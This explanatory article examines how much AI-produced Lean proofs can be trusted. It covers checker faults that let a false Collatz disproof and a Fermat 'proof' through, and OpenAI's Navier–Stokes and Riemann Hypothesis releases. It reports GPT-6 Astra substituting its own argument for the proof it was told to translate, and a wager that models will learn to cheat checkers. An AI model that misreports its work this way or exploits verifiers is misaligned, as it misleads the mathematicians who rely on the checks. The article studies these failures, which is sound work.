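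Comparator's design blocks this attack. According to its instructions, copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, it builds the submitted proof in a sandbox (a restricted environment) and exports it as data. Only the exported data reaches the kernel, and by then Hulin's metaprogram would no longer be running alongside it. The Collatz fault still got through because the bad definition was in the exported data.

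The September case came from a low-level function for cutting up text, not from the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the security company found the problem while trying out a method of code review with GPT-5.6. For one extreme input, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, while its compiled code gave the whole original text. Lean proofs can optionally use compiled code, so this contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the proof showed blue ticks. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

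A reader could have caught the false disproof by listing the theorem's axioms. The list contains Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth, which shows that the proof relies on the compiler. Comparator would also reject the proof unless the user had permitted that fourth axiom.

| Fault | Found by | What would have stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, fixed 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
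| Kernel, fixed 28 July (Collatz) | Ramana Kumar; his disproof was AI-assisted | Nanoda, if up to date |
| Kernel, fixed in the 21 August release (inconsistent comparisons) | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Nanoda |
| Kernel, fixed in the 21 August release (test for propositions) | Not named | Probably lean4lean, but not Nanoda |
| Text function, September | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | Reading the list of axioms |

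No safeguard in the last column deals with all five. Lean4lean, for example, had the Collatz fault but probably not the August one that also got past Nanoda. This is a reason to run more checkers and not to treat any fixed set of them as conclusive.

### What people contributed

Inspecting the formal statement and the list of axioms, as Lean's guides recommend, would not have revealed the Collatz fault. The fault made any statement provable, so the formal statement could be a faithful version of the conjecture's negation. According to Rapid7's entry, the proof of `False` used no axioms.

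According to the remark published with the wager, anyone who reviewed Kumar's proof, including Anthropic's model Claude, could find the cheat. Thomas explains that one way to find it is to write the bad definition out as ordinary source text, which makes Lean report an error before the definition reaches the kernel. So this episode shows that reading only the parts people normally read would have failed, not that a careful human reading would have.

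Gopinathan looked for what else the method could prove and found that it could prove `False`. A suspicious definition in the disproof would be a reason to reject only that disproof, but a proof of `False` by the same method shows that the fault is in the checker and has nothing to do with the Collatz procedure. It also gives the developers a small example of the fault, and gives everyone else a reason to recheck other untrusted proofs that Lean has accepted. None of this requires understanding the mathematics in the original proof.

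It doesn't strictly require a person either. After Selsam reported one of the August faults, an OpenAI agent produced two exploits from it. But someone has to decide that a proof the programs accepted is still worth investigating, and the Collatz problem's fame surely helped here. A false lemma deep inside a routine software proof would have attracted much less attention.

Max and Thomas have bet $256 on how long such human scrutiny will work. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and experienced Lean programmers discussing it take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Max expects models to get better at cheating faster than people get better at noticing it. Thomas thinks exploits are brittle because they need unusual code and Lean gives users many ways to inspect a definition,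 so a trick that passes one inspection tends to fail another.

Thomas has the better case for proofs of a manageable size, but he concedes that a small exploit inside a very large proof is "a completely different story", because language models can produce 100 million lines of code. The Arena's version of the Collatz exploit is about 1,100 lines long.

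## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and 722 manuscripts

Two checkers accepted the false Collatz disproof. The problem with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is different. Lean seems to have been right to accept the proof it checked, but that proof is not the one in OpenAI's paper.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether a fluid that starts out smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, called blow-up. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, dated 8 September 2026, that a fluid initially at rest can do so when a smooth outside force acts on it. About 10,000 AI agents, running at once on an unreleased model, finished the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model,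 took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version. OpenAI published the paper and the Lean code together and said that it did not intend to claim the prize.

Journalists gave the Lean code a lot of weight. Scientific American wrote that the certification "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness, and Quanta Magazine wrote that it gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The 166-page paper was much less useful to them. "The paper is not written for humans," the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Because few people could follow the paper and Lean had accepted the code, readers could easily treat the code as evidence for the paper.

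### Two proofs of one theorem

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain why this is a mistake. Suppose an AI system has a correct formal statement of a theorem and a written proof to translate into Lean. It drafts a Lean proof from the written one and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the new proof establishes the theorem, but nothing checks whether it follows the same reasoning as the written proof. If the written proof contains a mistake, the system can produce a proof that Lean accepts only by departing from the written one.

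They tried this with a small theorem:

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1.

In one test, GPT-6 Astra received a false proof that factorised the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The error shows at x = 0, where the left-hand side is 1 but the product is −1. The model was told to write this argument in Lean, but it returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the file might well conclude that the original argument was right. In another test, the written proof was correct, and the model still replaced it with a different argument.

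The same thing happened in the Navier–Stokes release. Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper concerns a differential equation whose input is a smooth function F and whose solution is N⁻¹F. It limits the size of the solution and its first m derivatives in terms of the derivatives of F:

- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest value of F or any of its derivatives up to order m, and Cₘ and Kₘ are constants. The paper claims that m + 4 derivatives of the input are enough to control m derivatives of the solution, but the Lean code uses m + 5, which gives a weaker result.

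The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives can enlarge it by about |k|ᵐ more. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the waves start out no larger than about 1/(1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺⁴, which leaves terms of about 1/(1 + |k|)³. Roughly r pairs lie at distance r from the origin, so the total behaves like the sum over r of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof requires the extra derivative because it makes the terms shrink like a fourth power, which is faster than necessary.

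So the paper's bound looks right, and the mismatch in this lemma is probably harmless. But the bound has not been machine-checked. Any later step in the paper that needs exactly four derivatives would rely on that bound, as would a mathematician who used the lemma in other work.

In the other example, the paper and the Lean proof differ more substantially. To show that two solutions of the equations must be the same, the paper bounds an integral involving the difference in their pressures. It cites a known theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, and its bound depends on one measure of how far apart the solutions are. The Lean proof replaces that theorem with a different inequality, perhaps because the facts it needs are easier to prove from scratch. The resulting bound also depends on how steeply the difference between the solutions varies, and Bastounis and colleagues show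 that the Lean bound does not imply the paper's.

The researchers established both mismatches by comparing the paper with a fixed version of the code, which they call "delicate and highly time consuming" work. They also asked GPT-6 Astra, which found each discrepancy in just over three minutes. They began their prompts by saying they were concerned about an unfaithful translation, which might have led the model to agree. But anyone can confirm the mismatch in Lemma 8.6, where the Lean theorem has `w.length + 5` and `w.length` is the paper's m.

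Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This is plausible, but it supports the call for peer review, because only the Lean proof has a machine check.

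They go further in their abstract, saying that translating a proof into Lean this way "may offer no confidence" in the original. This seems too strong. A referee who knows the theorem is true can at least rule out a false conclusion, and any lemma that matches its Lean version has solid support, though nobody knows which lemmas match until someone compares them. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder in general than any problem a computer can solve, because whether an expression makes sense can depend on a very hard question. That result covers the worst case, and people or models can still compare two particular proofs, as the study did.

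### Seventeen corrections in a day

The study appeared on 6 October, the day OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some results without one might contain errors, and described the manuscripts as raw research data.

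Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had taken from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Most of these revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements or clarified assumptions, and one updated a citation. Lean would not have accepted the faulty construction, so the three withdrawn papers were presumably among those without Lean proofs.

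Accounts differ on who found the faults. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credits an internal audit, whereas Infobae, relying on Scientific American, says outside experts detected the error behind the withdrawals. Neither version reflects well on the release, because an audit that found the error within a day could have run before publication, and if outsiders found it, they were doing OpenAI's checking without pay.

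The 17 manuscripts make up about 2% of the batch. This is a minimum, because it covers only what someone had found within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Finding these errors requires people who know each subject, and there are few of them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming.

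If each family has one main result, about 216 of those results had no Lean proof. If checking each one takes two referees a month each, checking them all would take one person about 36 years. The month is only a guess and may be too short, since the Kepler referees spent four years on one proof. Referees were already short of time. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports that journal editors receive more AI proofs than they can vet.

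Poor writing slows each check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the ones he looked at and thought their citation of other people's work had improved.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have been sensible, because experts could have started with results whose steps were not in doubt while OpenAI continued checking the rest. Experts would still have had to read the formal statements, and the Navier–Stokes mismatch shows that they would have had to check the written arguments too.

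The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians on the use of AI, asks individual researchers to disclose their use of AI tools and take responsibility for the correctness of their results, according to the London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. Whoever presents a result therefore has the duty to check it. This works when a mathematician has used a model to help with one paper, but it is hard to see who could take that responsibility for 722 papers at once.

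### Advisers with no power to decide

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) tried to work out what a company should do with results like these. The group grew out of anger over the Navier–Stokes release. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been working on a closely related problem and alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. On 11 September, 25 Fields Medallists published a statement criticising the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians.

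OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. According to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), posted on Terence Tao's blog on 21 September, they agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, whose nine unpaid members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. They offer advice to any AI company whose models matter to mathematics. Hairer had signed the Fields medallists' statement, so the group included at least one open critic of OpenAI.

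AGMAI says that it has no decision-making power at any company and that each company remains responsible for what it does. OpenAI narrowed the group's role further, saying that AGMAI would not advise on how fast the company pursued new mathematics internally.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September after a survey that drew over 600 replies, starts from the norm that authors understand their papers, have verified them and take full responsibility for them. It then sets out two routes:

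- **Someone understands the result.** A mathematician who fully understands the paper posts it as a preprint, submits it to a journal and gives talks to explain it.
- **Nobody understands it yet.** The company releases the result promptly, with citations to earlier work and a readable write-up. It names the model and publishes the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It formalises the proof as far as possible, says how it chose the problem and reports how many comparable problems the model failed to solve. It also pays for the work of understanding the result, while existing non-profit institutions decide who gets the money.

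Neither route makes publication wait for a human check. When nobody understands a result, AGMAI wants it published quickly, with enough information for other people to start work on it. AGMAI also made a smaller recommendation that companies supply machine-readable data linking the written proof to the Lean version, which would have helped Bastounis and colleagues a good deal. Such links would not prove that the two match, but they would show a reader where to compare them.

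### The Yang–Mills committee

A different committee took the opposite approach with a claim that OpenAI announced on 26 October. The company said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, by constructing it rigorously. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists, led by David Gross according to the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. They said they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. The same post reports that AGMAI called for immediate release.

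Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee said it was satisfied on 10 November. Its members had checked that the Lean formalisation matched the problem, and they published the code, which runs to about a million lines. They withheld the written proof, saying "we do not claim to fully understand" it. Pollack would have approved of this method, since his auditor reads the statement and leaves the steps to a machine. But the check did not establish that the 1,147-page written proof was correct, for the same reason that the Navier–Stokes code did not establish that OpenAI's paper was.

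*The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post by a critic on the same blog, reports that the committee eventually released the pages too, after "a good deal of controversy". Its members defended the delay by saying that they had not expected or asked for the claim and felt responsible for checking it before distributing it. They compared this to moderators screening papers before a preprint server posts them. One reader answered that the committee had in effect posted the title and abstract and withheld the paper.

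The reader has a point, because OpenAI had already announced the result. The committee's check delayed only the evidence, so for about two weeks the public had a dramatic announcement and no evidence to examine. The editors of the Annals did the reverse with the Kepler proof.

Outsiders could only begin to test the objection in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* once they had the code. The paper objects that the official description of the prize problem excludes proofs of "weak-existence", roughly those showing that some limiting theory exists without establishing its properties, and claims that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. The paper also points out that OpenAI had announced results about quantum chromodynamics (the theory of quarks) and a "completion of the Standard Model", which the committee's assessment on 10 November did not cover. Witten, who helped write the official description,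 calls the proof a "very important milestone". That does not settle the objection, because a result can be important without meeting the prize's terms.

### What OpenAI did with the advice

A common objection to advisers without power is that a company can ignore them and still benefit from their names. The 722 manuscripts came out a week after AGMAI's recommendations, so readers can compare the release with them.

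| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Release results promptly | Published 722 manuscripts within a week, but gave the Yang–Mills proof to a committee that held it back |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Record later changes | Keeps earlier versions public |
| Name the model and publish the prompts | Did neither |
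| Summarise the model's reasoning | Did so for 10 of the 372 families |
| Give the time and cost of each result | Gave an average |
| Formalise as far as possible | Formalised about 42% of the main results by publication |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave a total of roughly 4,000 problems attempted |
| Fund the work of understanding | Promised workshops and conferences, without dates |
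| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Announced three more results on 26 October |

OpenAI clearly took the advice into account, although it may have planned to do some of this anyway. It had said in September that it had solved more than 100 open problems, and mathematicians had been expecting the papers for weeks.

Anyone with enough skill can check a published proof, whoever produced it, but OpenAI left out the prompts and the model, so outsiders can't check its claims about how the model found the proofs. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI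 accepted much of the advice on helping people judge the mathematics, but less of the advice on helping them judge its product.

The worry about endorsement also has some support. Engadget described the results as "confirmed" by OpenAI's new advisory group, although AGMAI's published task was to advise on their release. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says, correctly, that the group had not endorsed the findings. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says that OpenAI formed the group, which contradicts the members' account. OpenAI seems to have claimed only that it consulted AGMAI and drew on its advice. But many readers will see the names of nine eminent mathematicians next to a list of results and assume approval, whatever the wording. The Association for Human Mathematics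 has called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI altogether.

Giving the advisers power would not obviously have been better. The Yang–Mills committee controlled when the proof came out, and it used that power to keep the proof from people who might have found something wrong with it. AGMAI's recommendations were public, which let Engadget report within days that OpenAI had left out the prompts and the individual computing times. If the mathematicians had joined the private advisory board that OpenAI first proposed, outsiders might never have known which recommendations OpenAI had rejected. AGMAI could reduce the risk of seeming to endorse a release by publishing a report afterward that compares it with the recommendations and says in the first line that AGMAI has not checked the proofs.

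## The Riemann Hypothesis proof: certified in a day, prize undecided

Levent Alpöge, one of the two mathematicians in the dispute with OpenAI over Navier–Stokes, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He works at Anthropic and found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. He published it only as Lean code, so there was no paper that might differ from the code. The next day the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. In December the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided whether to pay its $1 million prize.

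Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for a number s greater than 1 is the sum

1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average distribution.

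Alpöge's four-page note lists 20 steps dated between 6 October and 16 November, according to Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos*. He chose the direction and the analogies to explore, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Mint (2026) also quotes him admitting that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

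Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 24 years. Anyone who wanted to check the proof had to let programs check the steps, as Pollack's auditor does.

### A statement older than the proof

Alpöge did not write the formal statement. It was already in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it in a journal article 16 months before he released his proof. It is short:

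```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one there. The statement excludes 1 so that this value doesn't matter.

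The definition of `riemannZeta` needs more care. The infinite sum converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, and Mathlib gives the value 0 to an infinite sum that doesn't converge. If `riemannZeta` were defined by the sum alone, it would be zero at s = 1/4, for example, and the formal "Riemann Hypothesis" would be false simply because of the definition. Mathlib avoids this by using the extended function, but a kernel would have accepted either definition.

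A statement that other people have written and reviewed in advance is strong protection, because an author who writes both the statement and the proof can drift towards a version that is easier to prove. A model that tries thousands of variations has even more opportunity to do so. The people who wrote Mathlib's statement were not trying to make it fit a proof. They had also used the definitions. Loeffler and Stoll's project included a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which implies, for instance, that infinitely many primes end in 7. A badly wrong definition in the same theory would probably have caused trouble in that proof.

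Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who had commented on OpenAI's manuscripts, kept a public record of the checks. Head Topics reports that he also tested whether the new proof could establish other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a sensible way to check a definition, because a mistake in it may become obvious in its consequences.

Every reviewer could still have missed a mistake, and this safeguard is available only for problems famous enough that someone has stated them formally in advance. The joint certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, while Sutherland's record covers five theorems, including a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. For each theorem outside the certificate, a reader would want to know who wrote the formal statement and when.

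### From the source files to a certificate

On 12 November, eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof described as checked in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them: is the statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a fault in Lean? The communities' joint statement, whose full text appears in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), answers these questions in turn. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the joint statement.

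After settling the first question by pointing to Mathlib, the volunteers recompiled the code. A Lean project includes files that fix the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, so strangers can repeat the build. Dozens of people did so and got the same export file, which contains the proof as raw data. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a separate rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes exactly. The matching files show that everyone was examining the same proof and that it came from the published code, but they do not show whether the proof is correct.

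Next, someone added a file that contains only the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's 175,187 files could change its meaning. Two programs, comparator and the comparison mode of a checker called con-leche, then compared this statement with the theorem he had proved, and both found an exact match. Programs can settle this question because both statements are formal, but people had to judge whether Mathlib's statement matches Riemann's idea.

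Sutherland then listed the axioms. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard ones:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.
- `Quot.sound` allows a proof to treat equivalent objects as one, as people do when they call 1/2 and 2/4 the same fraction.

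Mathematicians use all three principles routinely. If the code had assumed the hypothesis itself or an unproved lemma, the list would have included that assumption.

On 29 November an organisation called Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to further relatives of the zeta function. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, an independent check confirmed that the code compiles and depends on exactly three declared external axioms, which stand for theorems that the code cites without proving. The same kind of report settled the question for Alpöge's proof, but here somebody still has to compare each axiom with the published theorem. An axiom that leaves out a condition may be false, and a proof that relies on a false axiom doesn't establish its result, even if every step is valid.

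For the fourth question, the volunteers ran several checkers on the export file, which malicious code in the source files could not affect. Nanoda took about 28 minutes and con-leche a little over three, according to Head Topics. Lean4lean also accepted every file, although five at first exceeded its limit on computing steps and passed only after Sutherland raised it. A person had to recognize that the first attempt on those five was inconclusive.

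The joint statement and Sutherland's record differ slightly on Lean's official kernel. The statement, dated 21 November, lists the kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. But *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that in the record's update of 22 November, the kernel's run through the whole export was still unfinished. By then the kernel had accepted each file separately, which is nearly as good. Another volunteer may have completed the full run, or the statement may have included the check before it was finished. This hardly affects the conclusion, since Nanoda and con-leche had both accepted the entire export, but a certificate should list exactly which checks have finished.

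### Checkers with soundness proofs

Running a second checker had not stopped the false Collatz disproof in July. Con-leche and another program, con-ron, offer a different kind of assurance. Each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contains no contradiction.

This soundness proof goes further than the tests on the Lean Kernel Arena because it covers every file the checker could receive, including one written to deceive it. It also addresses the possibility that Lean's logic is itself inconsistent. Extra checkers can't solve that problem, because every program that followed the logic correctly would accept the same false proofs.

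Even with a soundness proof, people still have to trust some things. Someone must read the proof's formal statement and confirm that it describes the program that actually ran, and the compiler or the hardware could also fail. But these doubts are much narrower than a general worry about bugs, and an author searching for a proof that exploits the checker would have very few weaknesses to use.

ENTER.CO attributes the guarantee to Nanoda and con-leche, but the joint statement names con-leche and con-ron. The difference matters because Nanoda was one of the two programs that accepted the Collatz disproof.

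All the programs that checked Alpöge's proof would have accepted it even if it had proved the wrong statement. Understanding AI overlooked this when it concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all the programs had unnoticed bugs at once, though that is nearly right. People had judged the statement before the proof existed. They also decided which axioms to allow and how many checkers would justify "full confidence". Programs did everything else, and nobody judged the argument itself. Sutherland put the chance of a problem at "approximately zero". Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human yet understood it.

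### Making the proof short enough to read

Much of the original code seems to have been unnecessary. Volunteers on a project called rh-trim found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it, and the rest builds the tools that the argument needs. But when they removed everything that the main theorems never used, the code shrank by only about 8%, and the reduced version did not compile. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes these attempts and adds that only one of the original files contained any comments.

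On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two rewritten versions of the proof. One has about 300,000 lines and a guide for readers, and the other has about 76,000 lines. At ten seconds a line, a person could read the shorter one in roughly 26 working days. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the shorter version takes an hour or two on an ordinary one. Claude wrote all the new code and its documentation.

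Sernau said he had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it across the old file boundaries and repackaged it. Some parts needed completely different arguments. The team had therefore produced a new proof of the same theorems, much as the Flyspeck team had done for Kepler's conjecture, so it had to run the checks again. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version on 26 November and found no errors, according to *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and Sutherland's results were also favourable.

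The original release had no licence, so for several days mathematicians had no explicit permission to reuse the certified proof's code. Sernau's versions have an open-source licence.

A proof can also become far shorter once an expert understands it. OpenAI's October manuscripts included a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the same problem. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said a few weeks later that he had reduced the argument to half a page. Nobody has shortened the proof of the full hypothesis in this way, but the number of lines in a proof is a poor guide to how much there is to understand.

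Several people are writing explanations of the proof. Rubinstein, with help from three AI systems, has set out the main argument in 15 steps. It builds on a version of the hypothesis that mathematicians had already proved for finite number systems. According to Root.cz, a central idea is to construct objects whose divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. (As a simple example, a whole number that is divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ but smaller than 2¹⁰⁰ must be zero.) Rubinstein's draft of 22 November had 265 pages, with several intermediate results still to explain. Two longer accounts have 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but AI systems did much of the writing and no person has independently reviewed either in full. Both need to be compared with the code before anyone relies on them, for the reason that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper made clear.

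Even a complete account may omit much of what mathematicians want. An author usually spends months on approaches that fail, and learns from them which steps matter and which are technicalities. Superinteressante reports that Terence Tao calls this surrounding knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof. Human authors pass some of it on without trying to. Alpöge's code contains almost none of it, and a kernel doesn't need it to check a proof.

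### What news reports made of the certificate

Many reports treated the certificate as settling the matter. ENTER.CO announced in its headline that the verification was now official. Xataka compared the kernel to an auditor and wrote that once it accepts a proof, there is nothing more to say. Hindustan Times more carefully described the result as the closest thing to a confirmation that anyone could offer for now.

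Reports about the prize tended to make the opposite mistake. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, published in December, discusses what the Clay Institute will face once someone has verified the work. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying the BBC, says the institute will consider an award after formal verification. Formal verification, in the usual sense of the term, had been complete for more than a week by then. The institute presumably means its own process, which starts with publication. But a reader who saw only the December reports could easily conclude that the Lean checks were unfinished or had gone badly.

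Alpöge wrote in his note that a written version of the proof would take more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November he said that this had been a joke and apologised, but The Week was still repeating the figure in December. The figure probably made the proof seem permanently unreadable while other people were shortening it.

### The prize rules

unwire.hk gives three conditions that a solution must meet before the Clay Institute will consider an award. The solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass after that, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. Each condition works as a blocking check, so meeting it does not guarantee an award. Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller* adds that the institute alone decides who receives the money, that it may divide the prize among several people, and that the rules do not mention AI.

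The institute's website still listed the problem as "Unsolved" on 22 November. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance". On the prize, he said that the rules dated from before AI and that "we haven't decided". As of December, no journal had published a complete human-readable account, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so the two-year wait had not begun. Even if a paper had appeared that month, the institute could not have considered it before December 2028.

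| Date | Who | What they did | What it conferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Loeffler and Stoll | Published an article describing Mathlib's formal statement | A fixed target for any later proof |
| 12 November 2026 | Kevin Buzzard | Published four questions for Lean proofs | A public standard, with no official force |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge | Released the code and a four-page note | A claim that others could test |
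| 21 November | The Lean and Mathlib communities | Certified the statement and the proof | A finding, but no publication or prize |
| 22 November | Andrew Sutherland | Updated his record of completed and unfinished checks | Evidence that outsiders could inspect |
| 25–26 November | Luke Sernau and colleagues; Michael Rubinstein | Released shorter versions; checked the compact one | A proof that is easier to check, and a licence to reuse it |
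| December | Clay Mathematics Institute | Discussed how its rules apply | Nothing yet |

### Whether the two-year wait still has a purpose

A waiting period gives mathematicians time to find mistakes, but the programs have already checked every step, and two of them have soundness proofs. No panel of referees could check the proof as thoroughly in two years, or even in twenty. Mathematicians can also use the theorem without the institute's permission, and people had begun extending the method within ten days. On this view, the wait only delays a payment that everyone expects to be justified.

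The chance that the proof is wrong is a reason, though a weak one, to hold back the prize for two years. More kernel faults like those of July and August could surface in that time, but rerunning the proof takes minutes or hours, and con-leche's soundness proof makes a surprise unlikely.

Understanding is a much stronger reason. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they expect that "a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them. If so, they want the new mathematics at least as much as the answer, which most of them had assumed for decades. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said he was "super excited" by the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that no human fully understands it. The certificate shows that the hypothesis is true but doesn't explain why. Eugenia Cheng, another mathematician,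 goes further, with an objection that no waiting period would resolve. She compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a fine achievement but not mountaineering.

Credit also takes time to sort out. On the day Alpöge released his code, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a separate draft proof of about 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on the problem for nearly twelve years without AI. Mathematicians were still reading it after programs had finished checking Alpöge's 17 million lines. The certificate supports Masullo's conclusion but not his proof, which will need ordinary refereeing. If it holds up, the institute will have two solutions to consider, as well as how much credit Claude should get for the first.

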